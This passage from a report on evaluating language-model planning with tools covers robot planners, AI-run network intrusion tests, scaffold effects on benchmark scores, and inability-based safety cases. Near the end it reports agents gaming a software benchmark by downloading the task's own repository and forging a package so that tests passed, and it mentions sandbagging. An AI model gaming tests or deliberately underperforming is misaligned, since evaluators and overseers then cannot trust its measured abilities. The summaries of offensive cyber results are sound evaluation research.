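5. The robot acts only if the tools confirm every condition. The model then looks again and replans.

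In one TAMPAgent run on a real robot, a toy penguin hid most of an apple. The model guessed that the apple was behind it and had the robot move the penguin, which brought the apple into view. Later, the tools found no way to place the apple in a bowl from where the robot stood, so TAMPAgent brought the robot closer before moving the arm.

Mishra and colleagues compared the system with two others that used the same model, GPT-6 Astra (2026), and the same tools. In Code as Policies, the model writes programs that call the tools directly. In Graph as Policy, helper models write and review a diagram of tool calls before the robot moves. These are the numbers of successful episodes in simulation with a wheeled robot:

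| Tasks | TAMPAgent | Code as Policies | Graph as Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple in plain view | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Something in the way | 75 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 56 of 100 |
| Apple hidden | 24 of 40 | 13 of 40 | 14 of 40 |
| All kitchen tasks | 139 of 180 (77.2%) | 103 of 180 (57.2%) | 110 of 180 (61.1%) |
| Three-room home | 14 of 15 | 14 of 15 | 14 of 15 |

The planning structure helped when the robot had to search or clear something away, but not on the easy tasks or in the three-room home. On a simulated humanoid robot with GPT-5.6 Sol (2026), over 30 episodes each, TAMPAgent succeeded in 53.3% and Code as Policies in 6.7%. The comparison with Graph as Policy is less fair because Mishra and colleagues left out that method's practice runs in a separate simulator. Those runs need models of the objects in advance, which a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen doesn't have.

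Mishra and colleagues state that TAMPAgent's guarantees are only as strong as its tools and perception. Even with every action checked, nine of the 100 episodes with something in the way ended with a fallen object or a wrecked scene, and another 16 ran out of time. The tools also can't check whether the model has understood the request.

The guarantee is weaker on a real robot because the model has to infer from its observations whether the robot is holding an object, which the simulator measures. The planner records this inference, and the rest of the plan depends on it. The real-robot runs were demonstrations without success rates. One ended early because the tools couldn't confirm a safe way to put down a toy dog that was blocking the target.

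For one task, in which the apple was in the fridge behind a cup, the researchers let each system practise in the simulator and keep notes. TAMPAgent and Graph as Policy succeeded on the third attempt and Code as Policies on the fourth. Learning this way takes little effort when software can restore the kitchen after each failure.

### Computer networks

Organisations hire security testers to break into their networks and find weaknesses before criminals do. Testers don't start with a full description of the network, but they can usually see at once whether a step worked. A system doing this work can therefore correct its plan without a formal verifier.

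Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) built 40 test networks of 22 to 50 machines each for *Incalmo*. When Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) wrote every command itself, it reached at least one important target in only 3 of the networks. It did so in 37 networks with an intermediate layer, where the model chose the next broad task and specialised programs carried it out.

The model did the planning in both versions, and the layer took over the execution. In an earlier test on ten of the networks, models without the layer completed at most 30% of the necessary tasks. The layer mattered more than the size of the model, since with the layer the smaller Claude Haiku 3.5 (2024) succeeded in most of the networks. But experts had built their knowledge into the programs, so the system had help with the rules even though it had no map. All the networks also had publicly known weaknesses.

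Wang and colleagues divided the work the other way round. In their system, CheckMate, a planner keeps a list of known facts, works out which actions are possible and chooses one. A language model carries out that action and turns the result into new facts for the planner. An ordinary classical planner couldn't work this way because it needs all the facts in advance.

On 120 vulnerable test systems, CheckMate's success rate was over 20% higher than that of Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 (2025), and CheckMate took less than half the time and money. The planner's reasoning is sound only if the model reports the results correctly. Both studies found that a model did better when other software took over part of the work, although they differed on which part.

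More recent models have succeeded on a harder network. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted route through it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models reached the goal in every completed run without human help, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. Twelve successes in a row are strong evidence of a high success rate, but a system that succeeds 78% of the time would still succeed in all 12 runs in about one of every 20 sets.

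In AISI's hardened cyber range, the models received a goal but no written solution, so they had to form and test their own ideas about how the network behaved. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. These runs are the clearest evidence here that a model can carry out a long plan without complete rules, as long as it gets quick and reliable feedback.

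The conditions favoured the models. AISI switched off their safeguards, and a setup error gave them more access at the start than AISI intended. The network was small and had automatic protection but no security team to respond. Results were more mixed in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, where Astra solved 86 of 226 security challenges based on real systems, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

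### When feedback is slow, costly or revealing

A method that depends on many attempts may be impractical when each attempt requires a physical trial, even if it would eventually work. A software test that takes one second can rule out 50 bad ideas in under a minute, but if each test requires growing cells for a week, 50 failures take almost a year. Physical trials also use up materials and can break equipment.

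Some failures end the plan altogether. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failure has a probability d of making further attempts impossible. If the attempts are independent and there is no other limit on their number, the chance of eventual success is

p / (p + d(1 − p))

With p = 0.05, the system eventually succeeds if no failure is final. Its chance of success falls to 84% if 1% of failures are final, to 34% if 10% are, and to the original 5% if all are. Checking each action in advance, as TAMPAgent does, matters more as d, the share of failures that are final, rises.

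A failed attempt can also reveal the plan to someone who wants to stop it. For example, a network's defenders may learn from an intruder's rejected step, as the intruder does. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that AISI's results are no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Most tests have been simpler than AISI's. *AEGIS* (2026) notes that earlier evaluations of language-model security tools mostly used single machines, simple network layouts, narrow tasks or simulations.

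This problem is worse for plans that depend on persuading people. Someone who turns down a request remembers it, may tell others, and may react differently to the next one. People also often hide what they think, so the result of a step can be unclear. The coin, liquid and kitchen tests didn't include anyone who could react to the plan, so they provide no evidence about how well these systems would handle people.

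Developers could test a plan before anyone acts on it by having a language model simulate how a customer or rival would respond. But if the same model also wrote the plan and judged the result, one misunderstanding about people could affect the plan, the simulation and the judgment, and the simulation wouldn't expose it.

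## How should a model be tested if others can give it tools?

In Singer and colleagues' network tests, Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) rarely reached a target when it wrote every command itself, but nearly always did when specialised programs carried out its choices. An evaluator who ran only the first test could have accurately reported that the model usually failed, and a reader might have wrongly concluded that nobody could use it to break into such networks.

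### Three things a test can measure

An evaluator can test the model by itself, the model in one fixed scaffold, or the best system that a particular actor could build with a given amount of money, time and expertise. The actor might be a company with skilled engineers or a criminal working alone.

| What the evaluator tests | A claim the result can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The bare model | "This model writes valid plans for 20% of these tasks by itself" | How well it does with a planner, a verifier or a way to run code |
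| The model in one fixed scaffold | "This product solves 60% of these tasks within an hour" | How well the model does with other tools or more time |
| The best system an actor could build | "A small criminal group couldn't carry out this attack within a month" | What a stronger group could do, or the same group with next year's tools |

Let P(m, s, b) be the success rate of model m in scaffold s with budget b. If S is the set of scaffolds an actor could build or obtain, and B is the most the actor can spend, the success rate of the actor's best system is

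max P(m, s, b), over all s in S and all b ≤ B

S includes using no scaffold, so a bare model's score is a lower limit on what the actor can achieve, not an upper limit. This assumes the actor has at least the budget used in the test.

A single system that reliably carries out a plan shows that the plan is possible, but to show that an actor can't carry it out, an evaluator has to rule out every scaffold available to that actor. An evaluator who claims that no system can carry out a harmful plan therefore needs evidence about the best system available to the strongest relevant actor.

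### What zero successes in 100 tries can show

Suppose a model without tools tries 100 harmful planning tasks once each and fails every time. If its chance of success on each try is p, the chance that it fails all 100 is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 0.03, so the evaluator can say with 95% confidence only that p is at most about 3%.

Now suppose somebody else can make 100 tries at one such task and has a sound verifier to pick out a plan that works. With p = 0.03, the chance that at least one try succeeds is

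1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

The test therefore can't rule out a system that succeeds 95% of the time, even though the model never succeeded. To show with the same confidence that an attacker with 100 tries has less than a 5% chance of succeeding at least once, the evaluator would have to show that the model's chance of success on each try is below about 0.05%. That takes about 5,800 failures in a row, or 58 for every try the attacker can make.

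This calculation assumes that all the tasks are equally hard. Suppose instead that the model always solves 3% of tasks and never solves the rest. A sample of 100 tasks would still miss all the solvable ones about 5% of the time, but 100 tries at a randomly chosen task would succeed only 3% of the time. The calculation also assumes that tries are independent. If the model gives nearly the same answer every time, 100 tries are only slightly more likely to succeed than one.

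If either assumption is false, the 95% figure may greatly overstate what repetition can achieve. But the calculation also holds p fixed. A planner or detailed feedback could raise p far above 3%, and the 100 failures don't limit how high it could go.

### How much scaffolds change scores

Researchers have known for years that tools and better prompts can improve a model after it has been trained. In 2023, Davidson and colleagues measured these gains by how much more training compute would have produced the same improvement. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* compares the gains from elicitation to those from five to twenty times as much training compute. More recent studies mostly report the change in score.

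SWE-bench is a widely used test in which models fix problems in real software projects. Teams enter the same models on its leaderboard with different scaffolds. According to *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026), a model's best and worst entries differ by a median of 15.6 percentage points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) solved between 168 and 317 of the 500 tasks, depending on which of nine scaffolds it ran in. Some of this gap may come from how much work each team put in. Even repeat entries with the same model and scaffold differed by a median of 5.4 points.

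*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) collects cases in which only the scaffold changed. Grok 4 (2025) gained 14 to 16 points on SWE-bench in its developer's own scaffold. GPT-5.4 (2026) rose from 69.7% to 77.0% on command-line tasks after an automated process improved its scaffold. Having fewer tools can also help. In another case, the success rate rose from 80% to 100% when the number of tools fell from 15 to 2.

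Small tests can exaggerate these effects. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), GPT-4o (2024) solved between 40% and 67% of 15 customer-service tasks, depending on the scaffold, a difference of four tasks. But when the researchers reran Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2026) without changing anything, its score rose from 73% to 87%, a difference of two tasks.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) found smaller effects in a much larger experiment, which ran three open models in three scaffolds on 642 software tasks with the same time limit. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

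| Model | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6 | 96.6 | 96.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5 | 96.0 | 97.7 |
| Inkling | 89.9 | 84.1 | 91.6 |

The scaffold made a clear difference only for Inkling. It affected token use more than accuracy for Kimi K3, which used 2.6 million tokens per solved task in mini-swe-agent and 1.3 million in Pi.

The lack of an essential tool can matter a great deal, even though the choice between similar scaffolds may matter little. All three scaffolds let the model run commands, so even in the simplest one it could write and run its own search program. The models also solved nearly all the tasks, which left little room for improvement. The gap was much larger in the robot experiments, where Opus 5 (2026) did far better when it could experiment than when it wrote each program once, although its thinking settings also differed.

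The choice of scaffold can also change which model looks best. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) studied nine sets of agent tasks, each with results from two or three scaffolds, and estimated how well the rankings would hold up under new conditions, on a scale from 0 to 1. Rankings of whole systems scored 0.94 to 0.99, while rankings of the models alone scored 0.15 to 0.84.

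For a test with t tasks and s scaffolds, the reliability of a model ranking is

R = V_M / (V_M + V_MT/t + V_MS/s + V_E/(t·s))

V_M measures the lasting differences between models. V_MT measures how much the models' relative performance depends on the task, V_MS measures how much it depends on the scaffold, and V_E measures the remaining variation. Adding tasks doesn't reduce V_MS/s, so if V_MS equals V_M and the test uses two scaffolds, R cannexceed 1/(1 + 1/2), or about 0.67. With eight scaffolds, the limit rises to 0.89. Hardy and colleagues found that even adding an unlimited number of tasks would have raised reliability by at most 0.10.

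The computing budget matters as well. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimated the longest cybersecurity tasks that models could solve 80% of the time, measuring length by how long a skilled person would need. For the strongest models, that length rose from about 2 hours to 14 hours when the budget increased from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. But on HealthBench, a medical test, every model stopped improving within its usual budget.

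In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) also let models submit up to 999 answers per run. In one condition, the model learned whether each answer was right, much as it would with an outside verifier. In the other, the program confirmed only that the answer had been saved. Repeated submission helped on every benchmark, but the value of feedback varied. McFadyen and colleagues kept their methods simple and describe the results as a lower bound on what models can do.

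### What current practice requires

Guidelines from METR (2024), a nonprofit that tests how well AI models can act on their own, say that a model "should be provided with the best available scaffolding + tooling". At a minimum, this includes a command line and a way to manage long tasks. Evaluators improve the system on one set of tasks and then measure it on another. They handle the remaining failures according to how easy they would be to fix:

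- A "spurious" failure, such as a bug that cuts off the instructions, has an easy fix that works for nearly all tasks. Evaluators should fix it or count the run as a success.
- A "real" failure has no obvious fix. Evaluators should try to remove it during development, but if it appears in the final test, it counts.
- A "tradeoff" has an easy fix that might cause problems on other tasks. Evaluators can fix it during the test, or try to fix it beforehand and count any failures that remain.

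METR's list of tradeoffs includes doing mental arithmetic or logic instead of writing code. A model that searches for a plan in its written reasoning when it could run a planner seems to be making the same kind of tradeoff. METR also treats a failure as real if fixing it would require tools that take a lot of work to build or find. That is reasonable when nobody has built the tool, but anyone can download a classical planner, so a failure that one would fix shouldn't count as real on those grounds.

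At the end of the procedure, evaluators should state in their report that they know of no easy way to raise the model's scores dramatically. METR calls these recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". In an overview of its resources, METR adds that the procedure can underestimate or overestimate a model if evaluators put failures in the wrong group.

UK AISI counts giving a model access to a command line, a Python interpreter or the internet as elicitation. Its checklist of good practice includes "ensuring appropriate use of external tools". The institute also uses elicitation experiments to compare what malicious actors with different skills and computing resources could get from a model.

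Companies that sign the European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI models, commit to "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation". Their evaluations must "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors relevant to the systemic risk scenario". The evaluations must also match the model's expected use, for example by giving it "equivalent scaffolding and/or tool access". Companies therefore have to test both the best system an attacker could build and the product customers will receive.

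The code also requires enough computing power for long runs, parallel runs and repeats, and suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Its glossary treats versions with access to different tools as versions of the same model, so testing only the version without tools would probably not be enough. But it doesn't specify which tools evaluators should include, so a developer could claim to follow it without testing the model with a planner.

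Many developers have safety frameworks that set out how they will test models and respond to dangerous results. A sample framework from METR (2025), which draws on the EU code, "requires state-of-the-art elicitation techniques to avoid underestimating model capabilities". Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight developers' published practices with the code. One entry records flexible token limits in cybersecurity tests. It also records results from weapons-related tests that count a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. This method measures the effect of repetition, but not what the model could do with different tools.

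These rules could become law in Britain, where the government is considering compulsory testing before release. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* points out that such a requirement would have to specify whether it covers only the model or also an agent with tools, credentials and network access.

### Safety cases based on inability

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In an inability case, the developer argues that the system couldn't cause a particular harm even if somebody tried to make it. The argument therefore doesn't depend on the model refusing harmful requests.

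A model that can't put the steps of an attack in order could still help criminals break into a company's network, because a planner can order the steps. A developer who cites this inability as evidence that criminals can't use the model this way would also have to show that the model can't describe the network well enough for a planner to use. A stronger argument would be that neither the model nor any available tool can find the weakness that the attack depends on, but even this would fail for criminals who could find it themselves.

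To make the case, the developer has to do at least the following:

1. Name the harm, the actors who might attempt it, and their skills and resources.
2. Identify a step that every route to the harm requires and that the model can't perform.
3. Show that no tool or person available to those actors could perform that step instead.
4. Give the model suitable tools and a realistic budget, and show that the resulting systems still fail.
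5. Allow a margin for better tools, and say when to repeat the tests.

The evaluator also has to check that the model was trying. The EU code requires techniques that minimise the risk of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs badly in a test. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* warns that software bugs and too little elicitation can also distort success rates. Reading the transcripts can reveal, for example, that a planner crashed before the model could use it.

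A safety case based on what a model can't do can become outdated even if the model never changes, because its tools may improve. If the developer runs the model on its own servers, it can repeat the tests and restrict access when a better tool appears. If it has published the model's weights, people can keep adding tools and the developer can't withdraw the model, so the safety case needs a much larger margin for future improvements in tools.

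### Separating the model from its tools

An evaluator can learn more from the same tasks by changing one part of the system at a time. These comparisons cover the main designs:

| Condition | Compare it with | What the difference shows |
|---|---|---|
| The bare model with a much larger token budget | The bare model with the usual budget | Whether it had run out of room to reason |
| The model can run code | The bare model with the same budget | Whether it can build tools for itself |
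| The model writes PDDL for a planner | Correct PDDL given to the same planner | How many tasks the system loses through bad descriptions |
| The model tries again after each rejection | A single try | How much repeated tries help |
| The verifier also explains each rejection | Rejections without reasons | Whether the model can use the explanations |

The evaluator should test several models under every condition, because a tool may help some models much more than others. On PlanBench, for example, writing PDDL helped GPT-5-mini (2025) but made almost no difference to Gemini 3 Flash (2025).

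Translation, delegation and repair need separate tests, since a model can be good at one and bad at another. To test translation, the evaluator gives the model a task described in ordinary language and has it write the formal files. A planner uses those files to produce a plan, and a simulator runs the plan under rules that the model can't see. This catches plans that are valid but solve the wrong task. A verifier that used the model's own files would accept them.

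To delegate well, a model must choose the right tool and use its output correctly. In *Agent Planning Benchmark*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked models to write complete plans, including which tools to call. When the researchers added 2 to 10 similar but irrelevant tools, GPT-5's (2025) accuracy fell from 77% to 55%. The drop was smaller, from 85% to 79%, when it planned one to three actions at a time with feedback from earlier steps. A test that supplied only the right tool would have missed this weakness.

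Sun and colleagues also removed tools that some tasks needed. GPT-5 recognised that the task had become impossible in 75% of these cases, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) did so in only 16%. Another language model graded the plans in these tests, so the scores are less reliable than those from a simulator.

To test repair, an evaluator can insert one known error into a correct PDDL file and give the model the planner's report. The repaired file should describe the original task. Some of the original tasks should be impossible, because otherwise a model that keeps adding facts until the planner finds a plan would look successful.

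A system with tools can also interfere with the test. Dan and colleagues found that the original version of their benchmark would give full marks to a program that replaced Python with a script printing "PASSED". When the network was open, Claude Opus 5 (2026) downloaded the task's own software repository in 25 of 642 runs. Some agents that couldn't download a software package forged one, and the forged package passed the tests inside their own workspace.

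In the new version, agents can reach only the model over the network, and the evaluator grades their changes in a clean copy of the software. Similarly, the evaluator in a planning test can take only the finished plan from the agent's workspace and run it in a separate simulator. The evaluator should also read any code, in case it only prints an answer that the model had already worked out.

Evaluators should report the budget for tokens, tries, verifier calls, solver time and human work with their results. UK AISI recommends plotting the score against the amount of computation. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget, the score there is only a lower limit on performance. METR (2026) says that a single score is fine if a larger budget barely changes it. Evaluators should also report results with and without feedback on correctness, because an attacker can often see whether a program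 works but may have no safe way to check a plan that depends on people.

### Objections to testing whole systems

Nobody can list every scaffold someone might build, so a test of the best system is never complete. This is a good reason to limit any claim based on the test to a particular actor, budget and date. METR recommends having another team try to improve the result, which gives some idea of what the first team missed. A developer can also show that an essential step is beyond every known kind of tool, which rules out many scaffolds without building them.

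Trying more scaffolds also tends to inflate the best score by chance. Suppose ten scaffolds each have a true success rate of 50%, and an evaluator tests each on 15 tasks. The best score will be about 70% on average. The evaluator should use one set of tasks to choose the scaffold and another to measure it, as METR recommends.

Cost is part of the difficulty. Hardy and colleagues estimate that about 14 tasks from each of nine benchmarks, costing roughly $8,100, could rank models with a reliability of about 0.71, while the full set cost over $47,000. This saving applies to rankings, but showing that a system almost never succeeds still takes thousands of tries. Developers will therefore usually need other evidence as well for rare but serious harms.

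Another objection is that the test may supply expertise the actor lacks. GPT-4's good results with a planner depended on domain files that experts had written, and a criminal may not have an expert to write them. Evaluators can address this by recording how much human help each system received and repeating the test with less. McFadyen and colleagues similarly point out that results with large compute budgets show what well-resourced actors could achieve, while results with small ones are more relevant to everyone else.

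However, the actor doesn't always need the expertise, because other people can copy a domain file or scaffold once an expert publishes it. Fu and colleagues also distinguish the tools a developer supplies from the programs an agent writes for itself. If a coding agent can build its own planner, a test that supplies one doesn't overstate what an unskilled user could do with that agent. The evaluator can check whether the agent can build one by giving it a computer without a planner and asking it to solve the same tasks.

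Finally, evaluators should keep testing models without tools, because these tests are cheap to run, are easy to repeat, and can reveal weaknesses that a scaffold would hide. A developer who wants to improve a model's reasoning needs to know whether the model loses track of blocks, even if a planner could track them. These tests also show how well a system might cope if its tools failed.

Tests with limited tools and small budgets are less reliable for predicting what systems will be able to do, because even the measured rate of progress depends on the budget. UK AISI found that the length of cybersecurity tasks models could solve grew about 60% faster over the past year when models had 50 million tokens instead of 2.5 million. Evaluators tracking progress should therefore repeat at least some tests with good tools and large budgets for each new model.
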